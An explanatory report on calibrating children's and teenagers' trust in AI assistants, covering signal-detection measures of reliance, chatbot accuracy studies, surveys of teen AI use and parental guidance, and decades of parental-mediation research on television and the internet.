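# Can parents and teachers calibrate young people's trust in AI assistants?

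## What calibrated trust is and how adults might influence it

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. Children and teenagers use assistants to do homework, look things up and talk about their own lives. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong, and young readers can't easily tell which from the wording because both kinds tend to be equally fluent. Parents and teachers often respond by urging caution. Whether caution helps depends on how good the assistant is and which answers the young person doubts.

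Researchers who study automation call the goal calibrated trust. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, take the term from earlier work by Lee and See and use it for confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. A young person with calibrated trust relies on the assistant where it is right and doubts it where it is wrong. Haritz and colleagues want schools to make this an explicit teaching aim.

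When an adult intervenes, a child may come to trust AI less, learn more about AI, or get better at telling good answers from bad ones. People easily confuse these results, but only the last is calibration. A child can become warier of AI, or pass a quiz on how language models work, and still accept the same wrong answers as before.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of mistake

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) describes trust as a user's belief that the AI will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is how the user then acts on an answer, by accepting, checking or rejecting it. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires watching what people do with answers that are known to be right or wrong.

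Crossing the quality of the answer with the student's decision gives four outcomes.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Student accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **Student rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate doubt |

The two kinds of mistake pull against each other. Srinivasan and Thomason gave medical doctors a run of 30 diagnostic problems with advice from a simulated assistant, and asked them after each problem how much they trusted it. Doctors whose trust was high accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses, against 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. So trust does affect reliance, but raising or lowering it trades one mistake for the other. (These were small groups of adult professionals, and nothing guarantees the same figures for a fourteen-year-old with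 a history essay.)

The table has no row for checking because a student who checks an answer still goes on to accept or reject it, with better information but less time left. Students also need to act on the problems they notice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A student who suspects an answer is wrong but hands it in anyway doesn't meet the second requirement.

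*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that a student's agreement with an assistant reveals nothing about reliance if she had already reached the same answer. Many studies therefore collect each person's own answer first and count only the cases where it differs from the assistant's. This makes reliance easier to measure, but the situation is quite different from that of a child who asks a chatbot because she has no answer.

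### Discrimination and response bias

In this field, discrimination means how much more often a person accepts right answers than wrong ones. General scepticism means being less ready to accept any answer, right or wrong. Better discrimination and more scepticism both reduce over-reliance, so a count of accepted errors cannot separate them. Researchers can distinguish the two using signal detection theory, a set of tools from psychology for judging how well people tell a signal from noise.

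Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice as follows. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right answers that a person accepts. The false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Then

$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FAR})]$$

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d' (read "d-prime"), is discrimination. It is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and it grows as the gap between those two rates widens. The second, c, is response bias, the tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of whether it is right. It is positive for someone who leans towards rejecting advice and negative for someone who leans towards accepting it.

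Suppose a student accepts 84% of a chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, which gives her a d' of about 1 and a c of about −0.5. After a teacher warns the class that chatbots make things up, she accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. Her d' is still about 1, and only c has changed, to about +0.5. Her over-reliance has fallen by about two thirds, but she now rejects half of the right answers.

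An experiment that showed her only wrong answers would have missed this. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI skill, make the same point about such tests in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. A test that gives credit only for catching errors rewards suspicion, so they recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and scoring both.

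Berger and colleagues pooled more than 41,000 decisions by adults on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When its answer differed from theirs, people switched to it in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Putting those averages into the formulas gives a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means weak discrimination and a marked lean towards rejecting the AI's advice. Discrimination did not consistently improve in the studies where the AI also explained its advice.

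That suggests over-reliance isn't always the problem to fix, but it may be weak evidence about children. The adults could form their own view of the case in front of them, and people are slow to give up a view they already hold. A pupil who has no idea when the Thirty Years' War ended has no view to give up.

### One hundred questions

An invented example shows why the assistant's accuracy matters. A student asks an assistant 100 questions, and it answers 95 correctly. For each question, she can accept the assistant's answer or work it out herself, in which case she is right 60% of the time.

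If she accepts all 100 answers, she gets 95 right. If a warning makes her reject 20 at random and answer those questions herself, she keeps 76 right answers and gets 12 of the 20 right, for a total of 88. If she instead rejects only ten, including all five wrong ones, she keeps 90 right answers and gets six of the ten right herself, for a total of 96.

If her assistant is right on only 50, accepting everything gets her 50 right answers. If she rejects 20 at random, she keeps 40 right answers among the other 80 and adds her own 12, for a total of 52.

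| What the student does | Assistant right on 95 | Assistant right on 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95 | 50 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 88 | 52 |
| Rejects 5 wrong and 5 right | 96 | 51 |
| Rejects every wrong answer and no right one | 98 | 80 |

The same scepticism leaves her with seven fewer correct answers with the strong assistant and two more with the weak one. Each wrong answer she rejects gains her 0.6 of a mark on average, and each right answer she rejects loses her 0.4, so rejecting answers raises her score only if more than 40% of those she rejects are wrong. With the weak assistant, she would exceed 40% even by rejecting answers at random. With the strong one, only 5% of randomly rejected answers would be wrong, so she has to pick out errors at more than eight times that rate to raise her score. Berger and colleagues reach the same general result in their model, where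 taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the human and can hurt when it is less accurate.

Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. For this student, the threshold is how strong a warning sign has to be before she should act on it. With the weak assistant, a sign that is equally common in right and wrong answers is enough, but with the strong assistant, the sign (such as an odd date or a nonexistent source) has to be about 13 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones.

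The example probably overstates her score, because it assumes that she does as well on the questions the assistant gets wrong as on the rest, and those are probably harder. If she could answer only 20% of them correctly, rejecting five wrong and five right answers would leave her with 94, slightly worse than accepting every answer. What a young person does after doubting an answer matters about as much as the doubt. If she looks up the answers she rejects and is then right 90% of the time, even rejecting 20 at random lowers her score by only one mark.

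### A moving target

How often current assistants are wrong varies with the product, the subject and the way the user asks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests leading models on hard factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model failed to get right, rather than all its answers. A low rate therefore means that the model mostly declined to answer when it would have been wrong.

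The overall leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declined or partly answered the rest. An assistant like that filters out some of the wrong answers a student would otherwise have to spot herself. A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, so the real gain is probably larger than the scores suggest.

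Results on more everyday questions are uneven. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays an NPR story on a study of seven chatbots, in which 13.9% of answers in October about how to vote in the US midterms were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, with Claude wrong or out of date one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases.

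Accuracy varies most on news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. The best answered 95.6% correctly, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the answer options, and fell much further, to between 19% and 70%, when the question contained a subtle falsehood. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the levels are dated. The last result still deserves parents' attention because children bring half-remembered facts to chatbots, and those mistakes can make an otherwise accurate assistant unreliable.

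Meanwhile the models keep improving. The EBU and BBC found that the share of news answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two studies published in 2025, in a comparison limited to BBC material. In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's new default model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine and law. Axios added that such changes could make people rely on ChatGPT more. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a further drop in factual errors on conversations that users had flagged as faulty. OpenAI chose those conversations because they are prone to errors, and warns that the error rates don't represent everyday use.

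If the assistant's errors fall from ten in a hundred answers to five, the student in the example needs roughly twice as much evidence before rejecting an answer. A rule of thumb that worked well in spring may lose her marks by autumn, even though she has become no more gullible. Rarer errors also give her fewer chances to learn what an error looks like. Researchers have the same difficulty, so they often plant errors. But in an experiment where half the answers are wrong, being suspicious of every answer will help students, even if it would harm them with the assistant they have at home.

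### Trust in facts and trust in a confidant

These definitions apply only when an AI's answer can be marked right or wrong. Nobody can do that when a teenager asks whether to forgive a friend or whether her parents are being unfair, so the answer doesn't fit in the table's columns and d' cannot be computed. Some personal questions do have a factual part, such as what dose of a painkiller is safe, and the definitions still apply there.

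Haritz and colleagues separate cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of performance, from affective trust, which rests on emotional response and a sense of being cared for. They also note that trust between people depends on the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability applies reasonably well to software, but benevolence and integrity, the qualities that matter most in a confidant, apply poorly. A chatbot that has been right about chemistry all year has shown ability at chemistry, but a child might well credit it with more than that.

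OpenAI's testing follows a similar division. Its system card has one section on factual errors and a separate test for emotional reliance, which measures the share of the model's messages that comply with company policy. For users it believes to be under 18, OpenAI trains the model to avoid romantic roleplay, not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and to encourage contact with parents, teachers or other trusted people when a teenager seems to need support. These standards depend on a view of what role an assistant should play in a young person's life. Parents can reasonably disagree about that role, and measuring accuracy won't resolve the disagreement.

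### How an adult could change a child's trust

In research on children and media, parental mediation means the ways parents manage, discuss or share their children's media use. Active mediation means talking with children about media, including explaining it, judging it and asking questions. Restrictive mediation means setting rules or technical limits on time, content or access. Co-use, which television researchers call coviewing, means using the medium together. Teachers can do all three. At this stage, accounts of how each might affect a child's trust are inferences from these definitions.

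What an adult says can affect either measure. "Don't believe everything it tells you" doesn't identify which answers to doubt, so it should mostly shift response bias. "It's good on photosynthesis, but look up the registration deadline yourself" could improve discrimination if it is true. Such advice can easily be wrong, because a parent who last tried a chatbot two years ago will be describing how it performed then. Asking "how could you find out?" instead raises the student's chance of being right once she has decided to doubt an answer.

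Restrictions change which answers a child sees. A ban on asking about medicines prevents over-reliance on that subject, but it also removes every correct answer the child might have used. If the rules match the assistant's real strengths and weaknesses, the adult is in effect separating reliable subjects from unreliable ones for the child, for as long as the rules last. The child's own judgement need not change, and she loses practice at making that distinction herself. She may also infer from a ban that the assistant is unreliable, which would push her towards general scepticism.

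Co-use can give a child feedback that she usually lacks when she uses an assistant alone. When parent and child check an answer together, the child finds out whether her hunch about it was right. But if the assistant is right 95% of the time, they will find only one error in every 20 answers they check, on average, so they would do better to check the kinds of questions it is weak on. A parent who accepts every answer without comment may teach the child to do the same.

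Schools can also teach AI literacy, the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and evaluate AI systems. Haritz and colleagues argue that calibrated trust requires a reasonably accurate understanding of when a system succeeds and where it fails, and that teaching can build this understanding. The research they cite suggests that such teaching could lower or raise trust, because AI literacy tends to lower trust in a system whose workings are hidden, while seeing more practical value in AI tends to increase reliance on it.

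## What surveys show about young people's trust and adults' guidance

Surveys can show how many young people use AI assistants and how many adults have discussed that use with them, but they can't measure whether young people's trust is calibrated, because pollsters don't see which answers a teenager accepts.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents in September and October 2025. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, report that 64% of the teens used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Of all the teens surveyed, 57% had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 45% had never used one for schoolwork.

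Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) gives a much higher figure. The US nonprofit, which campaigns on children's media, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 86% used AI. But its definition included the AI summaries that appear above search results, which 75% of the children had used or come across. The figure for chatbots alone was 67%, quite close to Pew's, and ranged from 58% among 9- to 12-year-olds to 77% among 16- and 17-year-olds. The summaries matter for trust because a child can read one without having decided to ask an AI anything, and a family rule about ChatGPT doesn't cover them.

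Young people's use of AI varies a lot between countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily, against 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain. Gallup's partner in that study, the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, ran its own survey of about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its report, *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, puts daily use at 46% in Brazil, 36% in the United States and 20% in France. The two surveys differ widely on young Americans even though the same lab was involved in both, and Pew's figure falls between them. The ages and the grouping of countries probably explain some of this difference, but each percentage is best treated as a rough estimate.

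### Advice and company

The figures for personal use differ even more, mainly because the surveys used different questions and based their percentages on different groups. In Pew's survey, 16% of teens had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In Common Sense Media's survey, 37% of the children who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all the children surveyed, well over twice Pew's 12%. A girl who complains to ChatGPT about a friend has discussed her feelings, but she may not consider that emotional support.

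Hinduja and Patchin (2026) surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about conversational AI, including companion chatbots. Gallagher (2026) reports in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* that, among the respondents who used it, 65.6% had done so for advice and 49.2% for emotional support.

| Survey | Whom the percentage counts | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (McClain and colleagues) | All US teens aged 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
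| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US AI users aged 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| Hinduja and Patchin (Gallagher) | US users of conversational AI aged 13–17 | Emotional support | 49.2% |
| Gallup (Gault) | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Companionship | 33% |
| Gallup (Gault) | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Advice of any kind | 68% |

Repeated surveys by one organisation are a better guide to the trend. The research institute RAND ran two surveys of adolescents and young adults in 2025. The share who asked chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% early in the year to 19% in November, according to *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*, a news item from AAPP, a US association of psychiatric pharmacists.

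Most young people still prefer to ask a person. Common Sense Media asked children whom they would turn to first, given the choice. For feelings and personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For questions about health or their bodies, 12% would ask a chatbot first, rising to 27% among daily AI users. For schoolwork, 23% would ask a chatbot first, rising to 38% among 16- and 17-year-olds. This question is probably more informative than one about trust in general, because children have to compare the chatbot with the alternatives, and their answers clearly depend on the subject.

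A European survey found a narrower gap, but it asked how easy young people found it to talk to chatbots rather than how much they trusted them. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* describes a poll of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026. About half (51%) found it easy to talk to a chatbot about personal problems or their mental health, compared with 68% for friends, 61% for parents and 37% for psychologists. A teenager can find a chatbot easy to talk to because it is available at any hour and won't look disappointed, yet still doubt its advice.

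Young people who use AI as a friend also report more loneliness, as Gault notes, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads to AI use, AI use leads to loneliness, or something else leads to both. In Common Sense Media's survey, a quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. This feeling is a matter of affective trust, which has little to do with how often the AI has been correct.

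### What young people say about trust and checking

Direct questions about trust are rarer than questions about use. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report on Britons aged 18 to 24, found that four in five had interacted with an AI companion. Only one in four trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit".

Pew asked teenagers how confident they were in their ability to use chatbots, and 26% were extremely or very confident. Teenagers who are confident in their own ability could either trust the answers or be suspicious of them. Another Pew question came closer to measuring trust by asking whether today's AI would do better or worse than people whose job it is to do various tasks. On hiring, 47% said worse and 15% better. On teaching a skill, 34% said better and 26% worse. Compared with doctors at diagnosis, more said worse than better, though a quarter weren't sure. Teenagers therefore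 don't seem to have one fixed level of trust in AI. The survey didn't test whether they trust AI more on tasks where it is stronger.

Common Sense Media also gave children a short knowledge test. Only 35% correctly rejected the statement that AI can distinguish true things from false ones, and just 10% were sure it was false. The researchers took this as a sign that most children overestimate AI. They may be right, but the item is a crude measure. The Artificial Analysis tests showed that some current models decline many of the questions they would otherwise get wrong, so a child who has seen a chatbot do this has some reason to answer "true". The item would also give credit to someone who thinks AI is useless.

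The best survey evidence on what students do with AI answers comes from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), for which the research organisation NORC interviewed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. Seven in ten used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 25% said they sometimes used an answer as it was, which is about one in six of all teens surveyed. Another 31% said they rewrote an answer to sound like their own work, and 35% said they fixed or improved it using what they knew. Students could choose more than one option, so these groups overlap.

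Using an AI's answer as it stands is over-reliance only if the answer is wrong. A student who copies 20 correct answers has a problem with learning, and perhaps with her school's rules, but her trust was well placed. Rewriting an answer in her own words doesn't involve checking it either. The survey option about checking, which 43% chose, describes students asking the AI whether their own finished work is right. A student who changes a correct answer because the chatbot disagrees is also over-relying on it, even though she appears diligent.

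### Why stated trust is a poor guide to reliance

In the British figures, far more young people use AI companions than trust them. The two findings are compatible, because someone who chats to a fictional character for fun doesn't need to believe it. A student may also doubt an assistant and still hand in its answer because the essay is due in ten minutes, or trust it a good deal and check anyway because the exam matters. Reliance depends on the stakes, the effort of checking and what else is available, and a question about trust doesn't measure these factors.

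A general rating of trust can't show how well students discriminate between right and wrong answers either. Two students might both say they trust ChatGPT "somewhat", even though one accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, while the other accepts 60% of each. The first student discriminates well and the second doesn't discriminate at all.

Trust ratings carry some information when researchers collect them close to the decision. Srinivasan and Thomason asked the doctors in their study about trust after every problem, and the ratings were related to how the doctors treated the advice. A teenager filling in a questionnaire has to average over months of homework, jokes and arguments with a chatbot, most of which she has forgotten. She may also know which answer adults would like to hear. Both Pew and Common Sense Media reached children through their parents, as is usual for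 surveys of minors, and some children may have been careful about what they admitted. Classroom researchers have found that students' self-reports did not predict their behaviour.

Even honest students can't report wrong AI answers in a survey if they didn't notice them. The students who are worst at telling right answers from wrong ones may therefore report the fewest problems.

### What parents know and what they permit

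Pew asked the parents in its survey, "As far as you know, does your teen ever use AI chatbots?" McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*, report that 51% said yes, against 64% of teens who said they used them. Parents seem to be uncertain more than mistaken, however. Only 18% said their teen did not use chatbots, and about three in ten weren't sure. The unsure parents could account for the whole gap of 13 points. (The published totals don't show how often a parent and child in the same family disagreed, which would be more useful to know.)

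About eight in ten of the same parents would accept their teen using a chatbot to search for information, roughly six in ten would accept help with schoolwork, and half would accept getting news, where chatbots' accuracy varies most. Fewer than a third were comfortable with casual conversation, and only 18% with emotional support or advice. These parents distinguish between facts and companionship, and seem less concerned about which facts a chatbot gets right. That distinction is defensible, but it doesn't help a child judge a chatbot's answers about recent events, such as last night's election results.

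Parents may also misjudge what their children do with AI. Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026) surveyed parents and children for *What kids and families think about AI across the EU*. Common Sense Media, which published the results, says parents tended to overestimate how often teens used AI for companionship and underestimate how often they used it to search for information, the most common use. If so, some parents may be preparing to talk about companionship when their teens mainly need guidance on searching for information.

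In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) found a different blind spot by analysing 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions, taken from communities for teenagers and for parents on the discussion site Reddit. Teenagers wrote most often about emotional support and advice (31% of their posts, against 19% of parents'), while parents wrote most often about romantic or sexual use (36%, against 25% of teenagers'). Berkane and colleagues suggest that explicit messages stand out when a parent reads a chat log, while a complaint about a friend looks like any other conversation. This is plausible, but only 139 of the posts came from the parenting communities, the writers were not from the same families, and a parent who has just found something alarming is much more likely to post.

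Bad advice about a friendship or a wrong date in a homework answer would be hard to see for the same reason. Children don't always tell adults what happens, either. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen something they felt wasn't suitable for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024), which drew on interviews with families, similarly found that parents underestimated how much their children used these tools.

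Eira, Rasouli and Charisi (2025), in *Parents' Perceptions About the Use of Generative AI Systems by Adolescents*, asked 159 parents of 13- to 17-year-olds in 19 countries how ready they felt to guide their children's use of AI. About 43% felt they didn't know enough about using AI responsibly to do so, and around 40% didn't keep track of what their child did with it. Parents who had never used AI were more likely than occasional users to agree that their teenager used it responsibly, so their view probably wasn't based on experience. Parents who used AI regularly felt better able to guide their children and were more positive about its effects. They may be better guides, or they may just trust AI more. Eira and colleagues recruited through social media, and three-quarters of the parents were European, so the percentages don't describe parents in general.

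### How many adults have talked about it

Estimates of how many parents have talked with their children about AI range from a fifth to more than half. When Pew asked parents whether they ever talk with their teen about using AI, just over half said yes and about four in ten said no. The share who said yes was 43% in households earning under $30,000 a year and 56% in higher-income ones. Common Sense Media surveyed children, and 56% said a parent or guardian had talked with them about using AI safely. In a survey by Liu, Wang and Yip (2026), cited by Berkane and colleagues, only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the previous six months.

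These results don't necessarily conflict. A conversation two years ago counts under "ever" but not under "the last six months", and a parent who asks "are you using ChatGPT for that?" has talked about chatbots without discussing appropriate use. The six-month figure is arguably more relevant to trust, because advice about what a chatbot gets wrong goes out of date quickly. But none of these questions covers what the parent said, so a talk about safety could have been entirely about not giving out a home address.

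Surveys measure schools' guidance on AI's accuracy separately from their guidance on other AI topics. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 73% of children said their school or a teacher had told them what they should and shouldn't use AI for in schoolwork, 56% said they had been told about using it safely, and 51% said they had been told how to tell whether its information is accurate and trustworthy.

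The NORC survey a few weeks later found much lower figures. When asked "Which of the following has a teacher ever discussed in class?", 44% of teens picked the rules on when to use AI, 30% picked safe use and 26% picked how to judge accuracy. The different questions almost certainly explain the drop. An assembly or an email home counts as the school telling students something, but not as a teacher discussing it in class. People also tend to tick fewer items on a list than they would agree to if asked about each one separately. Anyone quoting the 51% or the 26% should say which question was asked.

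The surveys agree that students hear most about the rules and least about accuracy. Even so, in the NORC survey, 35% of teens didn't know or didn't understand their school's rules on AI, about as many as the 33% who were allowed to use AI and understood the rules. More than a quarter said the rules varied a lot from teacher to teacher. All these answers depend on what students remember, so they may leave out a forgotten lesson, such as twenty minutes on made-up sources last autumn. Such a lesson probably isn't doing much for students' judgement, though.

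### Whether guidance goes with better judgement

The main findings of these surveys don't show whether children who get guidance check AI answers more, or check the right ones. The closest comparison is in Common Sense Media's March survey, where 59% of the children who used AI had talked with a parent about safety, compared with 36% of those who didn't use it. Most likely, parents raise the subject when they see their child using a chatbot, though a talk might also reassure a cautious child that it's all right to try one.

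A link between talk and checking would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 students copy answers unchecked and the other 500 check them. Parents talk mostly to the children they worry about, reaching 400 of the copiers and 200 of the checkers, and the talk persuades 100 of those copiers to start checking. A survey taken afterwards would still make the talk look harmful, because 50% of the students who had had it (300 of 600) would be copying answers, compared with 25% of the others (100 of 400).

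Suppose instead that careful families talk more, so that parents reach 400 of the checkers and 200 of the copiers, and that the talk has no effect. Then 33% of the students who had the talk would copy, compared with 75% of the rest, and the talk would look very effective. Income could produce a pattern like this, since Pew found that better-off parents were more likely both to talk about chatbots and to say that their teen used them. Adjusting for income would help with that problem, but not with parents who talk because they have already noticed something wrong.

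Surveying the same families repeatedly would at least show whether the talk or the copying came first. But a survey that recorded only whether students check answers couldn't distinguish students who check the doubtful ones from students who now check, or reject, everything.

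## What decades of research link to parental mediation of television, games and the internet

Cause and effect are just as hard to separate in the older research on how parents manage television, video games and the internet, but there is far more of it. Researchers have pooled dozens of studies, followed the same teenagers for years and run randomised trials of programmes for parents. They mostly measured screen time or harm, and seldom whether children believed the right things.

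### From television to the internet

The division of parental mediation into talk, rules and shared use comes from research on television. Valkenburg, Krcmar and colleagues (1999), in *Developing a scale to assess three styles of television mediation*, interviewed 519 Dutch parents by telephone about what they did when their children watched. They found three groups of questions whose answers tended to go together, and named them instructive mediation (now usually called active), restrictive mediation and social coviewing. Amy Nathanson, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, reviewed the earlier literature at about the same time and proposed much the same categories.

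Researchers still use the 1999 questions. *Meeting preschool screen time recommendations*, for example, asked parents how often, from "never" to "often", they forbade certain programmes, explained what something on television really meant, or laughed with the child about what they saw. A parent who explains things often therefore gets a high score for instructive mediation even if the explanations are wrong. That may not matter much when the message is that people shouldn't hit each other, but it would matter for AI, because a parent who regularly gives outdated advice about chatbots would score as well as one whose advice is right.

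The three categories fitted the internet less well. In *Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use*, Livingstone and Helsper (2008) found that the 24 rules and practices in a 2004 British survey fell into four groups. Talk and shared use merged into one, which they called active co-use. They point out that families can watch television together in silence, but sitting together at a computer tends to start a conversation. Rules split into two groups, one for bans on activities such as instant messaging and the other for technical restrictions such as filters. The fourth group was monitoring, or checking afterwards what the child has done.

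*Level Up! Refreshing Parental Mediation Theory for Our Digital Media Landscape* argues that the theory grew out of television studies and needs revising for games, social media and apps. An AI assistant is probably more like a 2004 computer than a television, because a parent and child who use an assistant together have to decide what to ask it.

### What the pooled studies found

*Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (Collier, Coyne and colleagues, 2016) combined 57 studies in three meta-analyses, one each for restriction, coviewing and active mediation. The outcomes were media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour. Across all four, restriction had an average correlation of −.06, so children with stricter parents scored very slightly lower. Coviewing had a correlation of +.09, so children who watched with their parents scored slightly higher. Active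 mediation had no significant overall correlation, though it was associated with a little less aggression (−.08), sexual behaviour (−.06) and substance use (−.11). It presumably had no such link with media use.

The figure for coviewing doesn't show that watching together is bad for children, because media use was one of the outcomes and watching television with a parent is itself media use.

In an earlier thesis with the same main title, Collier (2015) pooled 69 studies and added health to the outcomes. The averages were +.07 for restriction, +.01 for active mediation and +.09 for coviewing. The sign for restriction may have flipped because the studies and outcomes differed, or just because Collier scored the outcomes in the other direction. Averages this close to zero can easily shift when researchers include different studies or outcomes.

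The pattern is clearer when time spent on media is separated from the risks of using it. *Reducing Harm From Media* (Chen and Shi, 2019) pooled 52 studies with 74,159 participants. Restriction was more strongly correlated than talk (active mediation) with children spending less time on media, while talk and co-use were more strongly correlated than restriction with lower risks. *Is parental mediation negatively associated with problematic media use among children and adolescents?* (Fam, Männikkö and colleagues, 2022) covered 41 studies of gaming and social media use that resembles an addiction. It found significant correlations for talk and co-use but not for restriction, though the patterns were more complicated when the studies were divided into subgroups.

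Other researchers have since measured benefits as well. *Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting…*, presented in April 2026, draws on 639 effect sizes from 88 studies. Positive mediation, which usually means explanation and discussion, was more strongly associated with children's positive digital well-being than negative mediation or co-use was. Wang (2026), in *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries*, describes what appears to be the published version, in which co-use gave the most protection against negative digital well-being. Co-use looks slightly harmful in one synthesis and protective in others, and this seems to be largely because they measured different outcomes.

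*Empowering Parents to Protect Children Against Online Risks Through Digital Parenting*, also from April 2026, reviews 33 earlier reviews and meta-analyses. It concludes that combinations of strategies work best when parents adapt them to the child's stage of development, the culture and the family. This advice is sensible but so general that almost any result would be consistent with it.

### What a correlation of −.11 amounts to

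Squaring a correlation (r, which runs from −1 to 1) gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. The largest of Collier and colleagues' correlations is −.11. Its square is 0.0121, so differences in how much parents talked about media go with about 1.2% of the variation in substance use. The rest goes with other things in teenagers' lives and with errors in the questionnaires.

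Squaring r can make a link look smaller than it is, so it helps to convert r into percentages for two groups as well. Suppose half of a large group of teenagers have parents who talk a lot about media, and half of the whole group have tried a particular drug. If r is −.11, 44.5% of the teenagers with talkative parents have tried it, compared with 55.5% of the others. The table applies the same conversion to the other links.

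| Link reported by Collier and colleagues | r | r² | Outcome with more mediation | Outcome with less mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction and all outcomes | −.06 | 0.4% | 47% | 53% |
| Coviewing and all outcomes | +.09 | 0.8% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Talk and aggression | −.08 | 0.6% | 46% | 54% |
| Talk and sexual behaviour | −.06 | 0.4% | 47% | 53% |
| Talk and substance use | −.11 | 1.2% | 44.5% | 55.5% |

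A gap of 11 percentage points would be well worth having if talk caused it. Wang similarly argues that small effects on individuals can add up across millions of families. But Wang also cites Milosevic and colleagues' analysis of 16 European countries, in which family environment and socioeconomic status accounted for 43% of the variation in children's life satisfaction and supportive mediation accounted for 1%.

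Imprecise questionnaires weaken correlations, so the true links could be somewhat stronger. In *Meeting preschool screen time recommendations*, the questions on restriction had a reliability of 0.64, where 1 would mean no random error. If both measures behind the −.11 correlation were that unreliable, the true correlation would be about −.17, and the shared variation would rise from 1.2% to 3%, which is still small.

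### Scepticism, the outcome nearest to trust

One older survey comes closer to the question of whom children believe. In *Exploring the effects of active parental mediation of television content*, Austin (1993) asked 346 adolescents about television and family communication, and built an index of active mediation, meaning how often their parents helped them interpret what they saw. Teenagers who reported more active mediation were more sceptical of television, and they followed and discussed public affairs more. Of the features of family communication that Austin tested, including warmth, only active mediation predicted scepticism, and it explained little of the variation.

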